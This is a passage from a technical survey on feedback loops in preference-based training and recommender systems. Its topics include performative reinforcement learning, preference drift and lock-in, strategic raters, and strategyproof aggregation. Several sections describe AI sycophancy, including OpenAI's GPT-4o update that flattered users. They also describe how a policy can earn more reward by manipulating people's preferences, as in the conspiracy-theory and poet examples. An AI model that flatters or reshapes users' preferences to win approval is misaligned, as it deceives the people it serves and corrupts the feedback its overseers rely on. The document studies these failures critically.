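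Chen and colleagues ran these dynamics on human ratings of sets of four answers, 118 sets with cycles and 4,924 with consistent rankings. When the penalty was weaker or the reference followed the policy more closely, swings were larger in the sets with cycles and answers were less varied in the others. The researchers created the preferences by comparing each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness for one pair and clarity for another, so the experiment shows how cycles affect training but not how common they are among real raters.

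### When the policy changes its environment

A single answer to a fixed prompt ends the matter, but in a conversation the policy's answer affects what the user writes next. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let the deployed policy change both the rewards and the transition probabilities, which determine what situation, or state, follows each action. Write V(π′; π) for the total reward that policy π′ would earn in the environment that π brings about, with later rewards discounted. A policy π is stable if

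V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every π′,

and optimal if

V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every π′.

As with predictions, a stable policy may not be optimal, even with one state and two actions. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the rewards are ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, with ε > 0. Action a might be a plain answer and b a joke, which people enjoy more when jokes are rarer. Whenever θ is above zero, b has the higher reward, so the only stable policy always takes b and receives ½ per step. The average reward is ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = ¼. With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy receives an average of 0.525 per step, 5% more than the stable one.

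Retraining is harder to analyse here than in prediction, because a change in the transitions also changes which patterns of behaviour are possible. Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. They subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² from the reward, and prove that retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalized reward if

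λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

S is the number of states, γ is now the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p limit how fast rewards and transitions change with the policy.

The guarantee is extremely conservative. With 10 states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must be nearly 2 million. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 4.9 million. The reward would then have little effect on the stable policy, and the penalty would make it spread its behaviour as evenly as possible. This penalty also differs from the one in RLHF, which favours staying close to a reference policy.

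*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, drops the sensitivity assumptions and uses mixtures of policies instead. A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would earn more, on average, in the environments the mixture produces. Local stability is a weaker condition that weights the gains from changing actions in each state by how often the deployed policies visit that state, so it rules out improvement by small changes but not by large ones.

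A two-step game shows the difference. At each step the policy chooses action 1 or action 2. One is safe, and the other ends the game with no reward. The environment makes the same action safe at both steps, choosing whichever gives the deployed policy the worse chance of finishing. With an equal mixture of two nearly random policies, one leaning slightly towards action 1 and the other towards action 2, each action is safe half the time, and the policies finish about a quarter of the time.

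Always choosing action 1 at only the first step brings no gain, because it doubles the chance of finishing when action 1 is safe and reduces it to zero when action 2 is safe. But a policy that always chooses action 1 at both steps finishes half the time. The mixture is therefore almost exactly locally stable but far from globally stable. For every mixture in this game, some fixed policy has a chance of finishing that is at least 1/16 higher. Randomizing is not enough for stability when the policy affects transitions, although it was enough in performative prediction with a convex loss.

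The learner can approach local stability without any assumption about the environment by using an algorithm called Hedge. After each round, Hedge multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that grows with the reward that follows from it. An even mixture of all the deployed policies approaches local stability at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With the same 10 states, two actions and discount factor, the bound guarantees a gap from local stability of at most 0.5 only after about 139,000 rounds, on a scale where the highest possible total reward is 10.

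For global stability, the paper assumes that the transition probabilities always stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed set. They may jump around within that range, and the rewards may change in any way at all. A version of Hedge then brings the gap down to at most

γε_P/(1 − γ)³,

plus a term that shrinks with more rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, this floor is 0.9 for ε_P = 0.001 and 9 for ε_P = 0.01, which is almost no guarantee. The true floor may be much lower. The paper's lower bound for learners who see only sampled trajectories is 800 times smaller in this case, and it applies only up to a certain number of trajectories. A game like the two-step one does give a floor that no amount of data removes, but that floor is proportional to ε_P².

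If the policy does not affect transitions, ε_P is zero and the floor disappears. This covers a language model that gives single answers to prompts it does not influence. Hedge's update is then the same as training with a penalty for moving away from the last policy, which oscillates forever under cyclic preferences. The two results are compatible because the stability guarantee applies to the mixture of policies, while the oscillation occurs in the latest policy. With three possible answers and a λ of about 10.7, the mixture of the first 1,000 policies is stable to within 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the latest policy may still be circling. A developer who deploys only the latest policy does not get this guarantee. The guarantee also does not apply if users change how they reply as they get used to the system, because their replies are the transitions.

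## Reward models when exposure changes people's preferences

In the examples so far, raters judged a given pair of answers the same way in every round, and the policy could change only which pairs they saw. But people who have used a chatbot for months may come to like its habits, or grow tired of them. A reward model refitted to their judgments is then trained partly on preferences that the previous reward model helped shape.

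### Ratings that respond to the reward model

Suppose people rate answers with a number, and a reward model predicts the average rating of each kind of answer, x. When it gives one kind a high score, the policy produces more of it, and familiarity changes how people rate it. Hardt's equation for a stable signal plus feedback then becomes

average rating of x = s(x) + β(x)·h(x),

where h(x) is the deployed reward model's score and, as before, s(x) is the stable part and β(x) the feedback. If every β(x) is between −1 and 1, refitting without a penalty converges to s(x)/(1 − β(x)).

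If careful answers have a stable part of 1.0, flattering answers have 0.8, and feedback is 0.5 for both, their scores settle at 2.0 and 1.6. Retraining keeps the scores in the same order but doubles the lead of careful answers from 0.2 to 0.4, which changes the policy. If the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a weight of 0.2, training now multiplies the odds of a careful answer over a flattering one by 7.4 instead of 2.7.

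The order can reverse if feedback differs between the two kinds of answer. Suppose exposure hardly changes people's opinion of careful answers (β = 0.1) but makes them like flattery more (β = 0.5).

| Refit | Score of careful answers | Score of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| Limit | 1.11 | 1.60 |

Flattering answers rank first from the second refit onward. In the limit, the reward model predicts both average ratings exactly, so an accuracy test would find nothing wrong. The ratings are also sincere, because people now prefer flattering answers. Whether the new ranking is a mistake depends on whether a preference that the system produced should count.

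### What successive reward models can identify

The developer can recover the original order with the three-model calculation from the video example. For flattering answers, scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.2 give a β of 0.5 and a stable part of 0.8. For careful answers, scores of 0, 1.0 and 1.1 give a β of 0.1 and a stable part of 1.0.

This works only if people respond fully within each round and in proportion to the score. The score of one kind of answer must also not affect the ratings of another, which fails if repeated exposure to flattery makes careful answers seem cold. Finally, the scores must still be changing. Once retraining has converged, every change is zero and the ratio is undefined, so a developer who inherits a converged reward model would have to deliberately perturb it to learn anything about feedback.

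As with the videos, a small change in how people respond between rounds can also make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose the feedback on careful answers rises from 0.1 to 0.2 after the second refit. The scores are then 1.0, 1.1 and 1.22, which give a feedback of 1.2 and a stable part of −0.1. The true stable part is still 1.0, so people appear to dislike a kind of answer that they like.

### Preferences that drift towards the model's output

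In Hardt's equation, people respond to the latest model and have no memory of earlier ones. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, treat preferences as something that carries over and changes gradually. Each round has four steps:

1. The model produces K outputs.
2. Users pick one. Each output has features φ(x), a list of numbers of length 1 that might describe its style or topic. Users' preferences are another list, w, and the reward r(x) is the sum of the products of matching entries. The chance of picking an output is proportional to exp(τ·r(x)), where τ is how sharply users choose. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.
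3. The developer trains the next model on the picks, with no separate reward model.
4. Preferences move a fraction q of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

When K is very large, the third step has a simple form:

new share of x = old share of x · exp(τ·r(x)) / A,

where A is the average of exp(τ·r) over the old outputs. This is the ideal RLHF policy when the penalty weight is 1/τ and the reference is always the latest policy.

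Suppose two items have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they have nothing in common, and let τ = 1 and q = 0.5. The first item starts with 55% of the outputs, and preferences start at (0.55, 0.45). The first item's reward is 0.1 higher than the second's, so its odds rise from 0.55/0.45 = 1.222 to 1.222 × e^0.1 = 1.351, a share of 57.5%. Preferences then move halfway from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.575, 0.425), reaching (0.562, 0.438).

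The reward gap is now about 0.125. In the second round, the first item's odds rise to 1.351 × e^0.125 = 1.530, which gives it 60.5% of the outputs, and preferences move to (0.584, 0.416). Each round widens the reward gap, which increases the first item's share in the next round. After ten rounds, the first item makes up 98.7% of the outputs.

With fixed preferences, it would have reached only 77% by then, though it would still have taken over eventually. Drift can also change which item takes over. Suppose users prefer the first item as before, but the model starts by producing it only 20% of the time. If preferences are fixed, the first item catches up after 14 rounds and then takes over. If they drift, users come to prefer the second item after one round of mostly seeing it. Their preferences move to (0.38, 0.62), and the second item takes over instead.

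### Lock-in and reference data

Wei and colleagues prove that, when the model trains only on picks, every item has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and users' preferences match it exactly. If no other item has the same features, the system also converges to this equilibrium from any starting point close enough to it. They call this "winner lock-in". In the two-item example, an exact tie is also an equilibrium, but even a slight lean toward one item moves the system away from it.

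Their guarantee covers only starting points where an item already dominates. For the two items above, the guarantee requires a starting share above 87.5% and preferences within 0.25 of the item's features. The worked example starts far outside this region but still locks in.

A developer can prevent lock-in by mixing fixed reference data, such as human-made text or images, into every round. Let η be the share of training data that comes from picks. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and the preferences converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point if

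η·(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ)·(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ·e^(4τ).

L_p bounds how much the result of one round of picking and retraining can change when the model changes, and L_w bounds how much it can change when preferences change. The proof again uses the Banach fixed-point theorem, this time on the model and the preferences together.

The condition is far stricter than necessary. With τ = 1, it requires 99.7% of the data to be reference data. In the two-item example, if the reference data contain both items equally, a one-third share of reference data is enough to make the even split the only equilibrium. With a one-fifth share, there are two stable outcomes, and whichever item gets ahead settles at 81%.

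The single equilibrium depends on the reference data, so whoever chooses those data strongly influences what the model produces and what people come to like. Wei and colleagues use this to protect rare content at the lowest cost. In one experiment, they aimed to keep each of four kinds of image at 8% or more of the outputs. A uniform reference set that made up half of the training data missed this target for all four. A set concentrated on the four kinds met it while making up only a third of the training data, at a cost about 7% higher.

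The researchers tested lock-in on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 10,000 images, simulated users picked 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further on those picks. When the users started out preferring airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the training data was real images, both runs stayed close to an even mix. GPT-2, a small language model, behaved similarly on news text. When the simulated readers preferred sports, the share of sports text passed 90% within ten rounds, although the shares fluctuated more than they did for images.

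These experiments are good evidence that training on picks narrows a model's output, but weak evidence about changing preferences. The preferences were simulated, started entirely on one class, and moved only 1% of the way towards the outputs in each round, or at most 18% over 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues attribute the shift in outputs to the data mix rather than to changes in preferences. When they raised the drift rate to 30%, lock-in was slower at first, because the outputs were still varied and pulled the users' preferences towards variety.

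### Do people come to like what they see?

The model's central assumption is that people's preferences move towards whatever they are exposed to. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested something close to this with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered a language model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and inclined to form a bond with the user. Each participant got one version, chosen at random.

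In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. Wei and colleagues' model would predict the rise but not the fall. The effect of exposure on later ratings seems to differ between kinds of answer and can be negative.

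Attachment moved the other way. Participants rated each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this sadness grew in every group over the month, faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues call this a split between "liking" and "wanting". A developer who refits a reward model to engagement ratings would therefore find negative feedback on warmth, while one who uses a measure of attachment might find positive feedback from the same people.

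This is evidence that participants' preferences changed, at least in the sense of what they enjoy. If they had only started using the rating scale differently, their helpfulness ratings should have shifted too, but the warm and cold versions scored about equally on helpfulness throughout. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

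Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to affirm whatever users think. They assigned 1,364 people in the US to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. On a seven-point scale, the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the AI and from friends and family was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70). In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to do so because they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

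These effects are real but small, and people can also discount flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants in 30 decision settings. The AI advice was sycophantic but still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, apparently because they used the information in it and allowed for the flattery. However, they allowed only for the average amount of flattery, and they converged less when the researchers made the advice more sycophantic. A reward model that pushes a policy a little further towards flattery each round could therefore affect even users who know that chatbots flatter.

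### The GPT-4o episode

The best-known case of user feedback making a chatbot worse is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and started to withdraw it four days later.

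The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users, whose ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's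 interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The simplest explanation of the episode is that many people already gave agreeable answers a thumbs-up, and OpenAI gave those ratings more influence over training. This is over-optimization of an imperfect reward, which can happen even if no one's preferences change. The episode does not show that users' preferences, or the way they expressed them, changed. OpenAI reports no measurement of what users wanted before and after the update, and a few days is a short time for tastes to shift. To show the feedback loop described in this section, OpenAI would have had to keep the model in use, collect new ratings and find that people rated the same flattering answers more highly than before.

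### Training people to fit the reward model

Even a measured change in ratings does not prove that preferences have changed, because people may express the same preferences differently. A developer who learns rewards from comparisons has to assume some rule by which people turn what they want into choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed how people expressed their preferences by training them to follow the developer's assumed rule, rather than looking for a more realistic one.

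Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring: a move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. One rule for comparing paths, partial return, uses the points each path collects. Another, regret, uses how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions. Suppose path A makes five moves away from the goal and picks up three coins, while path B makes five moves straight towards it. A scores −2 and B scores −5, so partial return favours A. But A ends up ten moves farther from the goal than B, which loses more points than the coins add, so regret favours B.

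The researchers tried three ways to influence people's choices:

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach it, then test on a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

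The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The version meant to encourage partial return asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the version for regret asked which path reflected better decision-making. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training failed to carry over to the new game because it tired people out. Even without training, people's choices were closer to regret than to partial return, which also left less room for a shift.

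In most cases, the reward models learned from these choices led to good behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's choices. Training people in partial return was an exception when the test used the same game. People followed the rule closely, but the learned rewards performed comparatively poorly, so conforming to the assumed rule doesn't guarantee a better reward model.

This study shows changed expression and not changed preferences. The scoring was fixed, and the researchers set out to change only how people used it. With about ten people in most groups and a simple game, it says little about how large such effects would be among professional raters of chatbot answers. But it shows that a developer who rewrites the instructions for raters between two rounds can change the data without any change in what raters want. The three-model calculation would then mistake the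 new instructions for feedback from the policy. (People may also misreport their preferences deliberately, to influence what the system learns.)

### When optimizing for people rewards changing them

If a system can change what people want, its developer has to decide which of those people's preferences it should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this choice by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, an action a in state s leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). Their version adds the person's cognitive state c, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change c, and the reward becomes R_c(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good under one c and bad under another.

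In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates being shown them at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. Suppose the original Bob rates doing nothing at 0.

Ordinary training adds up rewards without specifying whose evaluation each one reflects, so that depends on how the developer collects the data. A recommender system trained on clicks uses Bob's evaluation at each moment. Showing him conspiracy theories over three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than doing nothing would earn. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for changes that a person cannot reverse. If the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always earn the most reward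 by changing them.

RLHF for chatbots usually collects judgments after the fact, which is closest to using Bob's final evaluation. A single step of influence is then enough to earn reward, because Bob approves of the influence by the time he judges it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may arise this way, as a policy learns to win raters over by any means available.

A developer could instead learn Bob's preferences once, at the start, and hold them fixed, which protects his original preferences. But if the developer first asks him after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, even if he later begins to change his mind. Refitting the reward model may not help, since Bob will ask for more of the same once the system has influenced him.

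Optimizing for a person's initial preferences doesn't prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one, but he hates it once he does. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he then rates each step at −10.

Shortening the system's planning horizon removes the reward for slow manipulation, but not for clickbait, which pays off immediately and costs trust only later.

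### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count.

| Notion | Evaluation that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Rewards anything that improves the final verdict |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences and can still change people |
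| Natural shifts | What the person would have thought at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping people's preferences improve, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do and allows clickbait |
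| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last notion is the paper's own proposal. A policy qualifies if the person would not rate it below doing nothing in any cognitive state they could reach. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that cannot be improved for the person in one of these states without making it worse for them in another. This allows influence that the person would welcome in every such state, but for Bob, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

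Each of the eight either leaves the system free to act but can reward harmful influence, or reliably prevents such influence but can leave the system with almost nothing to do. We also can't identify the harmful cases from the mathematics alone. If the example used exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated it at first but came to love it once he took it up, all the numbers could stay the same, yet many people would now want the system to go ahead.

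There are good arguments for accepting some influence on people's preferences. Tutors and therapists are supposed to change people, and a rule against doing so would forbid much of the help worth having. Preferences also change through friends, advertising and chance, not always for the better, so doing nothing isn't neutral. And people help one another, mostly in acceptable ways, without a theory of which of a friend's past, present or future preferences should take priority. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this, and suggest aiming for AI assistance that is acceptable instead of optimal.

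It is hard to define acceptable influence without relying on approval that the influence itself produced. A reasonable start is to ask people both before and after. A student who wants to learn statistics and is later glad to have done so approves both times, while Bob does not approve beforehand and Derek does not approve afterwards. But requiring approval both times would also rule out the exercise programme that Bob would have come to love, so someone still has to decide when a person's initial refusal should be final. Fitting a reward model only to the latest ratings cannot settle this, because those ratings don't record what people wanted before.

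## People who give feedback strategically

A listener who enjoys a song may skip it anyway, because she doesn't want her music service to play fifty more like it. This is a form of strategic classification in which people alter their feedback instead of their features. The listener gives up some enjoyment or spends some effort now to get a policy that suits her. Her taste doesn't change, which distinguishes this from cases where exposure shifts people's preferences.

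### Clicks that shape later recommendations

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a film service that sorts users into three types: horror fans, comedy fans and people who like everything. To add numbers to the paper's example, suppose a user likes 80% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, the service classifies her as someone who likes everything and recommends both genres equally, so she likes only 45% of its recommendations. If she ignores the comedies she likes, the service classifies her as a horror fan, and she likes about 80% of its recommendations. The service also benefits because she clicks more often.

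Her clicks are now a poor record of her taste, because she appears to dislike all comedies. If the service considers showing less horror because some of it is toxic, it will predict that she would ignore any comedies shown instead. That prediction may be wrong, because she clicked in response to the present algorithm and may behave differently under another one. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry also show that adding more user types to the service's model, which would normally improve it, can reduce clicks when users are strategic.

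Steering an algorithm this way can take a lot of patience. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She can decide whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long she continues. Suppose the singer holds her attention for 30 minutes and calm music for 10, and the service maximizes listening time. Calm music then becomes the better choice for the service only if she refuses the singer more than two-thirds of the time.

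She gives up some pleasure now with each refusal, so steering is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later recommendations. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical planning horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm, and the algorithm in effect steers the rest. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can make the required horizon much shorter.

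### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people give feedback strategically. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random, so differences in the recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

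The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the music people like in general. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the remaining third nothing about how the algorithm learned.

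Compared with people who were told nothing, those told about likes gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes (an average of 11.7 per session), and those told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer (an average of 6.4). Expecting personal recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, make 3.0 more quick skips, and spend less time on each song.

Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but that doesn't easily explain two of the results. People who read the instructions about listening time gave fewer likes, even though those instructions didn't mention likes. Expecting recommendations also made participants click more on other controls that no instruction mentioned, such as pause.

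If people use information about the algorithm strategically, to get better recommendations, that information should affect them more when they expect recommendations. The researchers were surprised to find no clear sign of this, though habits from real music services may explain it. Extra likes may also be sincere, because someone who expects recommendations has good reason to give honest feedback more often. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that feedback depends on what people believe about the algorithm, but weaker evidence that they misreport their taste.

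In the survey afterwards, some participants gave direct examples of misreporting. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted to hear more punk. Others ignored songs they liked, browsed privately or kept several accounts. About 47% of participants said they behaved strategically in daily use, 28% said they did not, and 25% gave ambiguous answers.

These percentages are rough. ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the percentages varied between sessions with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it. Even so, the behaviour seems common enough that a developer shouldn't treat every click as a sincere judgment.

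### Several raters and one policy

The listener and her music service both want her to hear music she likes. Interests conflict more when several people with different preferences train a single policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k raters, each of whom compares n pairs of answers. Rater i's true reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ_i. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these weights, and a strategic rater chooses as if her weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average true reward across raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

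Existing methods fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, two raters compare answers on two features, which might be brevity and warmth. Rater 1 values only brevity and rater 2 only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, while answer B has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75, and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which gives her 0.75 and rater 2 nothing. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater.

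A single rater can do much more damage by lying about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose nine raters each get a reward of about 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while a tenth gets nothing from A and 0.1 from B. Answer B is also full of emoji, which none of the ten care about. If the tenth rater pretends to love emoji strongly enough, B wins, and the total true reward falls from about 9 to 0.1. This worst case requires a method that lets one person's claimed preference outweigh the preferences of the other nine combined.

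### Why a median resists exaggeration

A reward model infers how strongly raters feel from how consistently they choose, so a rater can exaggerate a preference by choosing the same kind of answer more often than an honest rater would. Suppose five raters compare long answers with short ones, and a positive lead means a rater prefers long answers.

| Rater | True lead of long answers | Honest share of choices for long |
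|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 3 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 69% |

The average lead is −0.2, so a policy that maximizes average reward gives short answers. Suppose rater 5 now lies by choosing the long answer 95% of the time, which implies a lead of 3. The average rises to 0.24 and the policy switches to long answers. The lie also works if the developer pools the comparisons without recording who made them, because the share for long answers rises from 45.3% to 50.5%.

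The median lead is −0.4 before and after the lie. Rater 5 is already above the median, and moving further above it changes nothing, because the median depends only on which side of it each report is on. She could shift it only by reporting a lead below −0.4, which would make it more negative. The same lie would change an average, which depends on the size of every report.

Kleine Buening and colleagues build their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, on this idea. It has four steps:

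1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons by maximum likelihood (the "MLE" in the name).
2. Draw a confidence region around each fit, to allow for sampling error.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights within these regions.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

Honesty is a best strategy for every rater when data is unlimited, but with finite data, sampling error can push a median across zero, and a rater may gain a little by lying. The gain is at most on the order of κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies. With 10 features, 1,000 comparisons per rater and κ = 1, the bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants.

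The guarantee assumes that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. If brief answers are usually less warm, a rater may gain by lying about warmth to get briefer answers, even under a median.

### The price of strategyproofness

Taking the median discards how strongly people feel, even when they report honestly. Suppose three raters slightly prefer short answers, with leads of −0.1, and two strongly prefer long ones, with leads of 2. Long answers would raise total reward by 3.7, but the median is −0.1, so the policy gives short ones.

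Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best policy as raters and comparisons increase, with a loss on the order of

√(d/k) + κ*·k·√(d/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows. This happens if preferences are spread symmetrically, but it fails in the example just given, however many raters join in the same proportions. The second term grows with the number of raters. With 100 raters, 10 features and κ* = 1, bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 10 million comparisons from each rater, again ignoring constants. Real performance may be much better than this bound.

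Without the assumption about independent features, the loss is even larger, and in the worst case every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, by which a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must always follow one fixed voter. Suppose this voter values one answer at 1 and another at almost 1, while nine others value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The rule picks the first answer, for a total of 1, when the second would have given almost 10.

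Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for the loss their report imposes on everyone else. If the leads in the table were in dollars, rater 5's lie would cost the other four a total of $1.80, so she would pay $1.80 for a change worth only $0.80 to her. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies VCG to resource allocation when people report comparisons instead of amounts. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider such schemes impractical in many real applications.

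Ordinary RLHF may be safer than these worst cases suggest when raters always choose the answer they prefer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under that condition, a model fitted to pooled comparisons acts, on average, as if a randomly chosen rater decided each question. In the table, it would choose long answers 40% of the time, because two of the five raters prefer them. Rater 5 already votes for long answers every time, so cannot exaggerate that preference. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training.

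It also assumes that the model picks between two answers with the fitted probabilities. A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer is easier to manipulate. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), pooled RLHF can implicitly use the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks answers by how many comparisons they win, and this can reward misreporting. Suppose two raters rank four answers B, A, C, D and a third ranks them A, B, C, D. B wins eight comparisons and A wins seven. The third rater can change the result without misreporting how strongly she feels. If she falsely ranks B last, B wins only six comparisons and A, her favourite, comes first.

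Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that letting a random rater decide can also cause an arbitrarily large loss when a few people feel strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The loss was limited in their tests on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

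### Paid annotators and users

A paid annotator may never use the policy she helps to train, and her pay usually doesn't depend on how it behaves. She therefore has little reason to steer it, but she has a reason to save effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) predicts that unmonitored annotators will answer randomly for this reason, and models a company that offers a contract to an annotator, who then chooses how carefully to work.

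*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies paying annotators a bonus for passing checks on a sample of their work. The best check questions have answers the company is very sure of, and look like ordinary questions so that annotators can't save their effort for the checks.

Random choices shrink the inferred lead of one answer over another but preserve their order, whereas a strategic rater tries to reverse it. Suppose raters prefer one answer to another 88% of the time, a lead of 2 in log-odds. If a quarter of the choices are coin flips, the share falls to 79% and the inferred lead to 1.3. A shortcut such as always choosing the longer answer is worse than a coin flip because it adds a consistent bias.

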